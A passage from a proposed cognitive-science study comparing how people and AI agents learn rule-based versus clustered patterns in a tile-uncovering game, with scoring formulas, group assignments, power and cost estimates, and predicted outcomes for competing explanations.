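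A player who clicks hidden tiles at random uncovers seven blue tiles on average on either kind of board. On rule boards, an ideal player uncovers five: one in the row with the starting tile and 4/3 in each of the other three rows. The researchers would adjust how strongly the red tiles cluster until an ideal player also averages five on cluster boards. Both kinds then offer the same possible improvement, and one formula works for both:

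share of possible improvement = (7 − blue tiles uncovered) / 2

A player who averages six blue tiles scores 50%. *Rule preference* is a player's share on rule boards minus their share on cluster boards. A player with 60% on rule boards and 40% on cluster boards has a rule preference of 20 points.

The researchers would assign 512 people at random to eight groups of 64. Two groups would not practise the game. One would spend half an hour on word puzzles and the other on row puzzles, in which every row of four squares must contain two noughts and two crosses. Comparing the two groups would show whether relevant experience outside the game changes how people play it.

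| Preparation | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles | 64 | None |
| Row puzzles | 64 | None |
| No practice | None | 20 runs of a pretrained language model |
| 10, 100 or 1,000 rule boards | 64 for each amount | 20 for each amount |
| 10, 100 or 1,000 cluster boards | 64 for each amount | 20 for each amount |
| 1,000,000 boards of one kind | None | 20 for each kind |
| Row puzzles, then 1,000,000 cluster boards | None | 20 |

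Each agent except the language model would start from different random weights. Every learner would receive the same description of the controls and scoring, with no mention of patterns or rules. Each learner would then play 12 new boards of each kind in two blocks, with half of each group starting on rule boards.

Groups of 64 give researchers about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. Practising 1,000 boards at 20 seconds each takes about five and a half hours. The whole human study would take about 920 hours and cost roughly $13,800 at $15 an hour, the rate Cowley and colleagues paid.

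The possible explanations for the original difference predict different results:

| Explanation | As people practise more | People and agents with equal practice | Effect of row puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different inductive biases | People's rule preference stays high, even after 1,000 cluster boards | People's rule preference is higher | Little or none |
| Unequal practice on the game | People's rule preference approaches that of highly trained agents | About the same rule preference | Little or none |
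| Different experience before the game | People's rule preference falls slowly | People's rule preference is higher at first | Higher rule preference in people and agents |

More than one explanation could be correct. For example, people's rule preference might fall with practice but level off above the agents'. Unequal difficulty could not easily explain this result, because a random player scores the same on both kinds of board, and so does an ideal player.

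The comparison at equal practice might still fail, because an agent with random initial weights may play almost randomly after 1,000 boards. Its rule preference would then be near zero whatever its biases. The researchers should therefore also compare people and agents at equal skill, for example when each has achieved half the possible improvement on the boards it practised. Agents trained for a million rounds might also memorise boards instead of learning the rule. If the researchers kept 96 rule boards for the test, these agents would see each of the other 1,200 more than 800 times.

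If the row puzzles had no effect, half an hour might be too little to matter after a lifetime of looking at patterns. An effect would show that experience can create a rule preference, but not that people in the original study got theirs from childhood experience. Testing children of different ages on the same boards would help show when the preference appears.
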